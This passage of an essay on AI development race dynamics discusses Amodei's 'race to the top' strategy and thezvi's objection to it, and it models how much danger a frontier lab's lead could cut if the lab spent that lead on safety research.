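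Amodei's race to the top is a related strategy, but he admits that a company can pursue it from second or joint first place, as thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become more interested in the practice. thezvi objects that Anthropic's effort to reach superintelligence also encourages everyone else to race there, which is a bad bargain if Anthropic's own safety standards are still far too low. Amodei could reply that the others would race anyway and that Anthropic's absence would only remove a good example. That is plausible for companies with investors to satisfy, but less so the more Anthropic's own models set the pace.

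Deciding which developer is the careful one is also a problem. Each may believe that it is, and in Tan's model that belief alone can make every developer hurry. Embedded evaluators would help outsiders judge, particularly if the leader had said in advance how many months it would spend and on what.

Even a careful leader can't make its system much safer during a short lead. In Gan's baseline, each month of safety research lowers the danger at every later stage by about 8%. Seven weeks of research, the typical time a developer stays in the lead, would lower it by 13%, and seven months, the lead over Chinese developers, would lower it by about 45%. The 8% is an assumption, and these figures leave out the danger of keeping a capable system running during the delay. They also apply only to the leader's own system, unless the leader shares its safety research with the competitors who have just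 caught up. A two-year lead would lower the danger by 87%, but the longest lead Epoch AI has recorded, GPT-4's, lasted about a year.
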